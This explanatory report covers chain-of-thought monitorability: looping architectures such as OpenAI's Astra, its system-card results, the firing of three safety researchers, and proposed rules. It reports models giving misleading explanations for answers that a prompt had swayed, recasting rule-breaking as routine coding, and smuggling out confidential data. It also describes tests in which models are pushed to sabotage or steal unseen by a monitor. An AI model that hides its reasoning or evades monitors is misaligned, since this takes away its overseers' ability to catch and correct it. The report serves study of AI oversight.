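Here *h* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, *t* is the length of the text in tokens, and each logarithm is rounded up. The logarithms appear because a computer that adds numbers in pairs needs 13 rounds to add 8,192 of them. With 60 layers, *h* at 8,192 and *t* at 131,072, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations, so the model's depth is 5,160. Running the layers twice doubles the depth to 10,320, and running them for 1,000 steps without writing any text raises it to more than 5 million. Redwood found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000.

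A developer can calculate this number before training a model, which makes it useful for design decisions. But it measures how much a model could hide, not how much it does hide, so a model whose written reasoning has become gibberish still gets the same score.

### What people from rival companies asked for in 2025

The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues had 41 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Among them were OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several people who would criticise OpenAI the following year. The authors signed as individuals and state in the paper that it doesn't necessarily represent their employers' views.

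They described several ways developers could lose readable reasoning. Heavy training that rewards only correct answers might let the reasoning text drift away from ordinary English. Training the text directly, for example to be shorter or to avoid offensive content, might make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. New architectures might also let models reason internally, so that they "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". The paper cited research on recurrent depth as an example.

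They considered recommending that companies show users the whole chain of thought, so that users could report problems. They decided against it because a company that published this text would want to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, and might train the model to make its reasoning look respectable. A monitor would then be reading text shaped to protect the company's image.

The paper's recommendations were mild. Developers should build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer thinking about an architecture without monitorable reasoning "might consider whether to proceed", and should explain its decision if it released the model. The paper did not call for ruling such designs out, and it allowed that a small loss of monitorability could be worth accepting for a dramatic improvement in a model's alignment,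 meaning how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. He was describing an informal taboo, which nobody had signed a promise to observe.

### The leak and the reply

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the report's main passages. A person with knowledge of Astra's development told The Information that the technique improved the model's performance and would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their thinking. The report added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried that developers might adopt the technique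 and take it much further. The same day, OpenAI promised to release Astra with additional monitoring of its chain of thought, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". But he thought the amount of looping was probably limited, so that Astra still depended on written reasoning, though less than before. He mainly feared that a developer would next add loops until the model reasoned almost entirely in numbers. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, similarly said that once OpenAI had the technique working, the company could turn it up massively.

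Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and said that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that readable reasoning was fragile and getting worse, but said the causes did not depend on changes in architecture. Some critics softened at once. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, now called the change in depth minor.

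Pachocki's reply puts an upper limit on Astra's depth, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI built it. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which sounds like an admission that it uses some looping. Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI employee, would neither confirm nor deny any of it. The account of Astra's design therefore still rests on an unnamed source, and OpenAI has partly corrected that account but never flatly denied it.

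People also disagree about whether a factor of two is small. Astral Codex Ten sets out the case that it is. Developers have been adding layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3 and, by the blog's guess, 120 in GPT-4, and nobody treated that as a safety scandal. If Astra reached the equivalent of 180 layers by looping (also the blog's guess), the effect on hidden reasoning should be much the same as if OpenAI had built 180 real ones. Redwood agrees that the two are equivalent but finds this less reassuring, because depth has grown so slowly in ordinary models that doubling it by looping is like several years of normal growth at once. Raising the number of loops is also easier than building twice as many layers.

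Pachocki's fear of a race has a good basis in theory. If rivals believe that OpenAI has given up readable reasoning, they have a reason to do the same, even if they are wrong. For a few hours, well-informed people did believe something close to that, because they had only a leak to go on. According to Pachocki, OpenAI hadn't built the design they believed it had.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published its own figures two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares Astra with the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave each model tasks on which it might misbehave, then used three kinds of monitor to detect the misbehaviour. One had access only to the chain of thought, another only to the model's actions and answers, and the third to everything.

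Monitors that read only the chain of thought did substantially worse on Astra, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote almost none. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, much of the gap disappeared, except in two sets of tests. One was about destructive actions, and the other checked whether a patient's stated opinion had swayed an answer to a health question. In these tests, something in the prompt changed Astra's answers, but Astra gave a different, independent-sounding explanation in its reasoning.

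Comparing the models' reasoning at equal length helps explain the drop, but it makes Astra look better than it does in actual use, because customers get reasoning of whatever length the model produces. At medium effort, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower on almost every test.

Some of the change was in wording. On programming tasks that a model could complete only by breaking a rule, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the restriction, while Astra often described the same trick as an ordinary way of organising code. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, and a person who had convinced themselves that a shortcut was acceptable might write the same thing.

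Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but this was partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it did, as in one test where both models smuggled out confidential figures. Even a monitor that could see everything did significantly worse on Astra at most output lengths, according to the system card passage quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*.

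OpenAI also measured how well the models could control their own reasoning text when told to. A model could use this ability to hide something, though having it isn't misbehaviour. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer. Astra could sometimes evade a monitor when told to hide what it was doing, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal long reasoning inside innocent text.

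The UK's AI Security Institute tested how much mathematics the models could do without written reasoning. Astra could solve about half of the competition problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while for Sol the figure was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result, and the institute had little time for its tests. The institute found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable but compressed, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. An AI monitor might understand those phrases better than a person would. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* suggests studying whether AI monitors can follow reasoning that people can't, though people would then have to trust the monitor's interpretation without being able to check it themselves.

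### Did the loop cause the drop?

Tomek Korbak, joint first author of the 2025 paper, was by then at OpenAI, investigating why monitorability had fallen. He attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or any direct training on the reasoning text. As evidence, he noted that Astra's control over its reasoning had grown during the training that rewards correct answers, which had not happened with earlier models. He also noted that across several generations, models with more of this control were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

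The second piece of evidence doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because smarter models and loops would produce the same correlation. A loop gives a model more computation before each token, so it should also make the model better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Mowshowitz accepts that much of the drop came from greater capability but thinks something else must have contributed. Astra managed problems of 30.9 minutes without writing out its reasoning, three to six times the 5 to 9 minutes he would have expected from the trend in earlier models. He calls the unexplained part "dark matter". His expected range is a personal judgement, and leaked test problems could account for some of the excess. He also noticed that monitorability fell most in tests where a model might have something to hide, and he lists possible causes besides looping, such as a training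 change that accidentally put pressure on the reasoning text. Redwood says the cause is unclear and that public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

Nobody can say how much of the lost monitorability OpenAI gave up for performance, and how much it would have lost anyway, until someone tests it. OpenAI could do so by training two smaller models that differ only in whether they loop, then comparing them at the same level of ability. Outsiders can't run that experiment on Astra's design.

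If looping caused most of the drop in readability, OpenAI could recover it by removing the loop, and the lost performance would measure the monitorability tax. If greater ability caused the drop, every developer will lose readable reasoning as its models improve, whatever architecture it chooses. A company could then keep readable reasoning only by keeping its models less capable, a much larger sacrifice than removing a loop. Mowshowitz calls this the worst case and hopes OpenAI is wrong about the cause.

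### Profit or restraint?

OpenAI hasn't explained why it would have used the technique, so any motive is an inference, but profit is the obvious one. If the hypothetical lab that spends $4 billion a year on answering customers spends three quarters of that on reasoning text, making the reasoning a third shorter would save $1 billion a year, assuming each token costs the same as before. Any developer can get some of that saving without a loop by rewarding its models for being brief. Korbak and colleagues had warned that penalising length might make models skip important steps in their writing. Ordinary cost-cutting could therefore gradually make reasoning less readable without anyone deciding to give up readability.

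OpenAI also seems to have held back, since it could presumably have looped more than it did. Mowshowitz believes it limited the technique partly to protect the chain of thought, but a company that cared only about profit might have stopped at the same point. As Astral Codex Ten explains, each extra loop increases the compute needed for every token, so a model with a fixed compute budget can write fewer tokens, and beyond some point the extra loops aren't worth the lost tokens. Developers also don't yet know how to train a model to loop until it has solved a problem. The blog guesses that the best number of loops for OpenAI was between two and four. We would learn more about the company's priorities if deeper looping became clearly profitable and it still refused to do it.

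Readable reasoning was also useful to OpenAI. When its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company and its outside investigators worked out what had happened largely by reading the agents' chains of thought. Greenblatt, who helped with the investigation, said it had relied heavily on them. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools for customers, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says came at "significant compute cost". So the company was spending more on monitoring while releasing a model that gave the monitors less to read. The two decisions are compatible if OpenAI expected the monitors to catch enough from the model's actions, but each further drop in readability makes the monitoring less useful.

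### Other companies' designs

Google tried a less readable design before OpenAI did. Its DiffusionGemma model refines a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing one token after another, and it carries a set of unreadable numbers from each round to the next. Redwood therefore rates its opaque serial depth as high. By June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers had published a study of the model's transparency, reporting that interpretability tools can often reveal what the numbers represent. Redwood welcomes that work but doubts that it can fully replace readable reasoning, and expects it to become less effective as models grow.

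Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a cheaper substitute for attention that moderately increases the model's depth, which Redwood finds somewhat concerning. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scores high, but Redwood attributes that score to a flaw in its own measure. Apart from such exceptions, depth in open models has hardly grown in recent years. This is mild evidence against a race so far, but it doesn't cover closed models such as Claude and Gemini, whose designs are secret.

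A company can also damage readable reasoning by mistake. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accidentally trained some of its models on their reasoning text, which may be why Claude models used to have much more control over that text than OpenAI's did. He thinks Astra has now caught up. Anthropic gained nothing obvious from the error, so competition could at most have contributed by making the company rush.

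### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had co-authored the 2025 paper before joining the company. Balesni had spent the summer on a proposal that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's reasoning. The proposal resembled an earlier draft by Greenblatt.

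The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI began an investigation within weeks of The Information's article. The company's security staff suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni says the staff named him as Greenblatt. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had talked to him using disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

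CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few other details. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, though this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

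In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking anything to The Information and say the article damaged their own work on limits across companies. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help, so talking to him was part of Korbak's job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt also denies being the source of the leak.

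Balesni went further in a post quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), saying that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He had just lost his job when he made this claim about OpenAI's motive, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. A company that had lost a valuable secret would investigate the people who discussed it with outsiders, whatever their views on safety, but a leak would also be a convenient excuse to fire employees it found awkward. The second explanation is a little less plausible, at least for Korbak, because a month earlier he had publicly supported OpenAI's account by saying that the architecture wasn't to blame for Astra's lower monitorability.

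Whatever the motive, the dismissals may discourage others. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but at least some people at OpenAI have probably become more careful about whom they message.

The case also shows why even developers acting in good faith could struggle to agree on limits to their designs. Each would first need to know how its rivals' models are designed, which companies keep secret to prevent copying. Anthropic has the same problem. In October, it gave METR's staff nearly the same access as its own employees, but told those employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. Achiam adds a safety argument for secrecy, which is that a newspaper that describes a new technique helps every developer build more capable models. The article that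 alerted the public to looping also publicized it to developers, which would be harmful if looping is as dangerous as Greenblatt fears.

### Was readable reasoning always too fragile?

Achiam thinks the whole dispute rests on a mistake, because the readable chain of thought was always too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety. He calls plans that depend on it "definitely doomed". He thinks protecting it has been worthwhile so far, but he wouldn't make it a principle. He wants researchers to find ways of understanding models that go well beyond the text they write. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, predicts that within a year, monitors based on mechanistic interpretability will be at least as good as reading the chain of thought.

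Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, replied that nobody should break a useful tool early just because it will break eventually, especially without a replacement. Achiam answered that coordinating an industry around something so brittle was unsound from the start. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees with Achiam. Although Nanda leads a team that studies models' internals, he called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability, and dismissed the idea that interpretability will make up for its loss. He isn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's depth, but he is worried about a gradual slide towards many loops.

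Achiam is probably right about the long run. Astra's results suggest that models will need to write less as they improve, and Pachocki himself says that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing". But a company pays the monitorability tax and gets the benefit year by year, so readable reasoning can be worth its cost this year even if it stops working in 2028. Fragility matters more when a company has to invest up front, as with a long negotiation with its rivals or a safety strategy that it can't replace quickly.

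Korbak wrote, while working at OpenAI, that monitoring the chain of thought was a core part of the company's protection against misaligned models and had no good substitute. Greenblatt doubts that strong mechanistic interpretability will arrive within a year, and adds that monitors of a model's internals could overtake chain-of-thought monitors simply because the text becomes worthless. If readable reasoning is going to fail, a company needs a working substitute before that happens, so interpretability research on finished models becomes more urgent as cheaper reasoning makes the text less useful.

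## How could rules or agreements protect interpretability?

In the two-lab example, each lab gained $250 million a year by dropping its readable design, whatever its rival did. Governments and companies could remove that gain by making readable designs cheaper to keep or by penalising a lab that drops one. They could also let each lab see what the other has built, so that the two can hold each other to a promise to keep their readable designs. Most proposals concern readable reasoning, because competition threatens readable reasoning more than research on finished models.

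### Matching the remedy to the tax

In an analysis published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in September 2025, Delaney and colleagues compare the monitorability tax on a developer with what society gains from readable reasoning. They consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, and argue that the size of the tax determines which is needed.

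The example of the two labs shows why it matters how much worse the readable design makes the model. In the table, only that amount changes, and each lab's private benefit from the design stays at $350 million a year. As before, each lab promises to keep the design as long as the other does.

| Performance lost | Revenue lost if only one lab keeps the design | What a dollar next year must be worth today for the promise to hold | Yearly fine that would work instead |
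|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $300 million | No promise needed | None |
| 2 percent | $600 million | 42 cents | $250 million |
| 5 percent | $1.5 billion | 77 cents | $1.15 billion |
| 10 percent | $3 billion | 88 cents | $2.65 billion |

At 1 percent, a lab keeps the design out of self-interest. At 2 percent, two companies that expect to compete for years could keep a promise to each other. At 10 percent, a company that fears running out of money, or thinks the next model will decide the race, would probably break its promise, so a government would have to intervene. The fine must be larger if the government might miss a breach, rising from $2.65 billion to $5.3 billion if it catches only half of them.

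A foreign lab that can ignore a domestic rule could take customers from both domestic labs. A government can partly prevent this by applying the rule to every model sold in the country, but its own companies would still lose sales abroad unless other governments joined in. Requiring a readable design also stops being worthwhile if it makes the model too much worse. In the example, each readable design is worth $2.15 billion a year to the lab and outsiders together, so society would do better without one that reduced the model's value to customers by $3 billion.

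Nobody can measure how much efficiency is lost by keeping a model's reasoning readable until a model with unreadable reasoning outperforms the best readable ones. The think tank's team informally asked some technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient unreadable reasoning would be by the time AI matches people at most intellectual work. The median answer was ten times, though the researchers disagreed widely. At that ratio, a lab that spends $4 billion a year on answering customers would save $3.6 billion, and hardly any company would give that up voluntarily. One member of the team guessed that even a threefold gain might be too much to resist. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, he describes himself as "pretty undecided" about the whole effort, which he thinks could backfire.

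Waiting to measure the tax is risky too, because by then one company will have built the better model and will be selling it. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend steps that make sense however large the tax turns out to be. They say developers should publish monitorability tests in their system cards, governments should prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers should look for ways to monitor the next architectures in case the current ones don't last.

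### How would anyone check?

An inspector could start by asking to see a model's chain of thought, which customers often can't see. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of what outsiders could verify about AI models in use, OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries of their reasoning. Google shows the full text in one of its own tools but gives software that connects to the model only a coded signature.

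Because a model can reason without writing, the inspector would also need to know something about its architecture. One possible check is to measure how much computation the model does for each token. An ordinary language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model that runs all its layers twice does about four. An inspector who knew how many parameters the model uses for each token would notice the difference. A company could hide the second pass by overstating that number, so the inspector would need a reliable figure for it.

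International agreements are harder to verify, since a government may help its own companies cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses technical measures such as limiting the connections between chips and using classifiers to check what a model is being used for. Some need years of research before anyone can rely on them. The paper also warns that it may be very difficult to secure verification against highly capable AI systems that are trying to defeat it.

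### What Redwood wants companies to report

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the news about Astra's looping, would leave companies free to choose their designs but make the effects on monitorability public. Redwood asks them for three kinds of information.

Companies would report the opaque serial depth of their models, which measures how much computation a model can do between pieces of readable text. Pachocki gave a report of this kind when he said OpenAI's models were within a factor of two of GPT-4, but outsiders can't convert that into a number because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design. Redwood suggests comparing a model's depth to that of an open model, whose depth anyone can calculate. A company might say that its deepest model in regular use has 2.3 times the depth of a particular Qwen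 model. An outside evaluator would confirm the figure. Redwood thinks the evaluator could do this without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report a false statement.

Companies would also share their evidence about monitorability roughly every six months and let outside experts run their own tests. In one such test, testers give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, such as fixing a program while stealing a password, and try to get it to do the harmful task without a monitor noticing. They might begin with a simple instruction, then improve the wording, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. A model that can evade the monitor only after heavy training is more reassuring than one that can do so after a single sentence of instruction.

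Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies such designs, what evidence would convince it that one was safe, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants companies to disclose roughly how much of their research computing and how many of their researchers they devote to these designs.

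The reports would also cover unreleased models that were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This matters economically because abandoning a prototype costs a company much less than abandoning a finished product.

In the two-lab example, such reports would make a promise easier to keep. The 42-cent figure in the table applies if a lab discovers a broken promise after one year. If discovery takes two years, the cheating lab collects its $600 million twice, and the promise holds only if a dollar next year is worth at least 65 cents today. With a three-year delay, the figure is 75 cents.

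The main drawback of reporting for companies is that they would have to reveal secrets. Redwood acknowledges this and allows them to redact intellectual property. A company could try to evade the plan by keeping a prototype just below the threshold, or by moving the hidden reasoning somewhere that adds little to the measured depth. For example, several copies of a model could pass their internal activity to one another instead of writing messages. Redwood notes that this could greatly reduce monitorability with little effect on the measure, and asks companies to disclose such communication separately.

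Davies and Bearman propose a broader set of disclosures. A company would give qualified outsiders access to the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture. It would also report how legible the text is, whether it is faithful, how much harmful behaviour the monitors miss, and how much better they perform with the chain of thought than with actions alone. In an audit of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, they found that all three fully reported only the comparison with actions alone and partly reported the rest. The companies use different tests, so their scores are hard to compare.

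A developer might learn to do well on the published measures without becoming any easier to monitor. Davies and Bearman therefore leave the choice of test to the developer, so that it can't train for a fixed one. But that choice also lets the developer pick a flattering test and makes comparison harder still. They accept that disclosure doesn't guarantee anything, as Astra's release showed.

### Ban the design or test the model?

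A stricter rule would forbid certain architectures. Davies and Bearman report that Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, want developers to commit to transparent architectures and would consider regulation. A developer that wanted to move away from readable reasoning would have to show that the change hadn't made its models harder to monitor.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has suggested a rule based on testing models, whatever their design. Companies would agree to use a model, even internally, only if it can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. Testers would try hard to get the model to sabotage without being caught, much as in Redwood's tests. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice. Hubinger would begin with a joint statement by the companies or a call for legislation.

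This rule would give interpretability research a commercial value that it mostly lacks. Suppose a lab with $10 billion in yearly revenue expects a new model to raise revenue by 30 percent. Each month of delay costs it $250 million. If the model fails the test and a better monitor would let it pass two months sooner, the monitor is worth $500 million, or ten years of the hypothetical interpretability team's budget. Under an architecture ban, the same lab could comply without doing any interpretability research.

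The test also covers causes of lost readability other than architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, but so does better text prediction in early training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The study measures these two abilities, not monitorability itself, but it suggests that a ban on loops would address only part of the problem.

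A supporter of architecture limits replied to Hubinger that a test comes at the worst possible time, when employees have worked on the model for months and the company badly wants to release it. If the model fails, managers can argue that the testers pushed it too hard or that a slightly better monitor has solved the problem. Removing a loop would mean repeating an enormous training run, so they would probably settle for something cheaper, such as a little extra training to tidy up the reasoning.

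The evidence may also arrive too late, because a new architecture could speed up progress in silent reasoning while making little difference at first. Suppose today's models can solve 4-minute problems without writing out their reasoning, and this time doubles with each generation of ordinary models but triples with each generation of looped ones. After one generation, the figures are 8 and 12 minutes, a gap that could easily have another cause. After four, they are 64 and 324 minutes, but by then the company has built its business around looping.

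Hubinger answered that it is easier to get a design withdrawn once there is clear evidence against it than to get people to give up one that might turn out to be harmless. This is true for an outside regulator, which would need to justify a ban. The argument is less convincing for a company judging its own model, since the evidence has to be strong enough to outweigh the cost of another training run.

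The test has other weaknesses. It covers only the kinds of sabotage that testers think of, while a person reading a chain of thought can notice something nobody was looking for. Its result depends on the monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The newer model missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it could also read the full reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning contained plausible excuses, but OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the result or give the number of records. By contrast, OpenAI had found in 2025 that reading the chain of thought helped monitors in almost every setting it studied.

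OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluation less effective and harder to compare with others. A developer under Hubinger's rule could similarly weaken the test by controlling which monitor the testers may use.

An architecture ban could leave loopholes because someone has to define the forbidden designs. One participant in the discussion thought a ban could define models that reason indefinitely without writing, since opaque serial depth gives a precise measure. Another doubted that anyone could write a rule clear enough to enforce. A depth limit of, say, twice GPT-4's would also stop developers from getting some of the same hidden reasoning by adding many more ordinary layers.

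Under either rule, the developer bears most of the burden, and customers bear some of it through higher prices or less capable models. But the architecture ban affects the company early, before it has spent much on the design. The supporter of architecture limits suggested combining the ban with the test, so that the ban reduces the pressure on the test. That seems sensible while nobody knows how well the tests work, though it makes agreement harder because companies would have to accept both rules.

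### What the industry's own forum recommends

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In January 2026, its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that developers publish monitorability tests and avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice". It also advised developers to prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight.

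The brief, published eight months before OpenAI released Astra, gave an example close to the present dispute. A developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. However, the preference applies only "all else equal", and all else is not equal when the less readable design is cheaper or works better. The brief adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. A company can therefore choose an unreadable architecture without breaking any promise.

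### Could rivals legally agree?

A firmer agreement between the companies might violate competition law. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, even some made with good intentions. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that an engineering society couldn't justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. An agreement not to use a cheaper or more capable architecture could face the same objection, since its purpose is to stop companies from competing in a particular way.

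A standard for readable reasoning might be legal, since courts allow many industry standards and the companies could argue that this one gives customers a more reliable product. But a company's lawyers may advise against signing an agreement whose legality depends on that argument. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an article in a newsletter critical of the large companies, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described those companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors, so he would probably be unsympathetic to a request for an exemption.

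AI companies already cooperate to some extent. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect rivals who copy their models. Each company benefits because the exchange protects its own products, but under an agreement on architecture, each would have to give up a possible advantage.

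Other arrangements carry less legal risk. A company can promise on its own to keep a readable design, because that isn't an agreement with a rival. Reports to an independent evaluator are probably safe too, especially if the evaluator publishes only a few figures. A law requiring every developer to use readable designs wouldn't be an agreement among the companies either, and they are free to lobby for such a law together.

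According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in July 2026. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which brokers police one another under government supervision. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release. Government supervision could make joint rules easier to defend in court, but the companies that pay for such a body would have a reason to keep its rules mild.

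Trade secrecy is a larger obstacle than antitrust law to every remedy that requires knowing a model's design. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as saying it would "generally seek" to share architectural information with evaluators if it was highly relevant to risk. Google DeepMind has said it may grant access to raw reasoning for a specific purpose. In both cases, the company decides when the need is great enough.

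### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks to the public, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require readable reasoning or forbid any architecture.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Under the code, developers send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including a high-level description of its architecture. The code mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought as an example of a new safety measure that developers might use. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the code as turning the monitorability reporting that researchers requested in 2025 into a filing to the AI Office.

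This arrangement avoids much of the trouble over trade secrets, because the report goes to a regulator that must keep it confidential. But it does little to reassure rivals, because they can't see each other's reports. A developer could comply on paper with a vague description, and the AI Office would need enough technical staff to notice.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. For a lab with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, slightly more than the $250 million it gained by dropping the readable design. A fine of that size could change the lab's decision if it were certain and came every year. But the fine would be for failing to assess or report a risk, so the lab could still drop the design if it did both properly.

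By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI Office had acted against any developer over readable reasoning, though it may have asked questions in private. In the United States, Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Altman for a risk assessment after Astra's release. AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating how AI companies contain their agents and disclose incidents, but neither the senator's request nor the investigation sets rules for model design.

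The lawyers O'Keefe and Winter (2026) go further in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that companies must not make AI more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. Courts could support that principle by making developers of unreadable models pay for more of the harm they cause. In the two-lab example, a lab kept the readable design once it had to pay for about a quarter of the harm. The injured person would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is harder if nobody can read its reasoning.

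### Paying for interpretability with public money

Governments can also make interpretable systems cheaper to build or more profitable to sell. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the American government do both. It argues that companies are unlikely to do enough interpretability research because the work is risky and may bring no immediate profit. The government could fund this research with grants, prizes and tax credits. It could also promise to buy a tool that meets a stated standard, so that developers know they will have a customer if they succeed.

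The memo also proposes joint research with companies and interpretability organisations, aimed at weaknesses that matter for national security. Government experts would look for ways to make a model fail, and interpretability researchers would try to find the cause and fix it.

Agencies buying AI for high-stakes work could favour interpretable systems by adding the expected cost of hidden faults to each system's price. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and an interpretable one $12 million. If the agency expects hidden faults to cost it $3 million with the opaque system and $500,000 with the interpretable one, the totals are $13 million and $12.5 million, so it buys the interpretable system.

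But nobody knows how to make such estimates. The memo acknowledges that agencies would need to rank systems by interpretability, and that no good ranking exists yet. A company could exploit this by presenting an impressive research programme alongside a model that its own researchers barely understand. The government would also have to buy a great deal to change a leading lab's design. The lab in the example needs another $250 million a year, so an agency that buys $500 million worth of AI from it would have to pay 50 percent more.

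Research grants are easier to defend. Taxpayers pay for them, but everyone can use published results, and neither antitrust law nor trade secrecy prevents a university from publishing its own work. The money would probably do more good at universities and nonprofits than at companies, which might use it for research they would have done anyway or describe ordinary engineering as interpretability.

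Public funding could also reduce the monitorability tax itself. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought contains information about its answer. For example, if a model might give any of four answers, its reasoning is informative if a reader can use it to rule out two, but not if all four still seem equally likely. The method doesn't reward the model for satisfying a monitor, a reward that might teach it to deceive that monitor.

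The team tried this on models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because the researchers had trained it to be short. Monitorability improved in every case. If the method works on leading models, a developer might recover some readability without giving up a profitable architecture. But reasoning can predict an answer without revealing why the model chose it. For example, a model that wrote "I will approve the loan" and then approved it would score well without giving any reason for the approval.

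### What companies had promised by December 2026

The best-known commitment is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the accord calls on companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee the work. None of these four points mentions architecture or readable reasoning.

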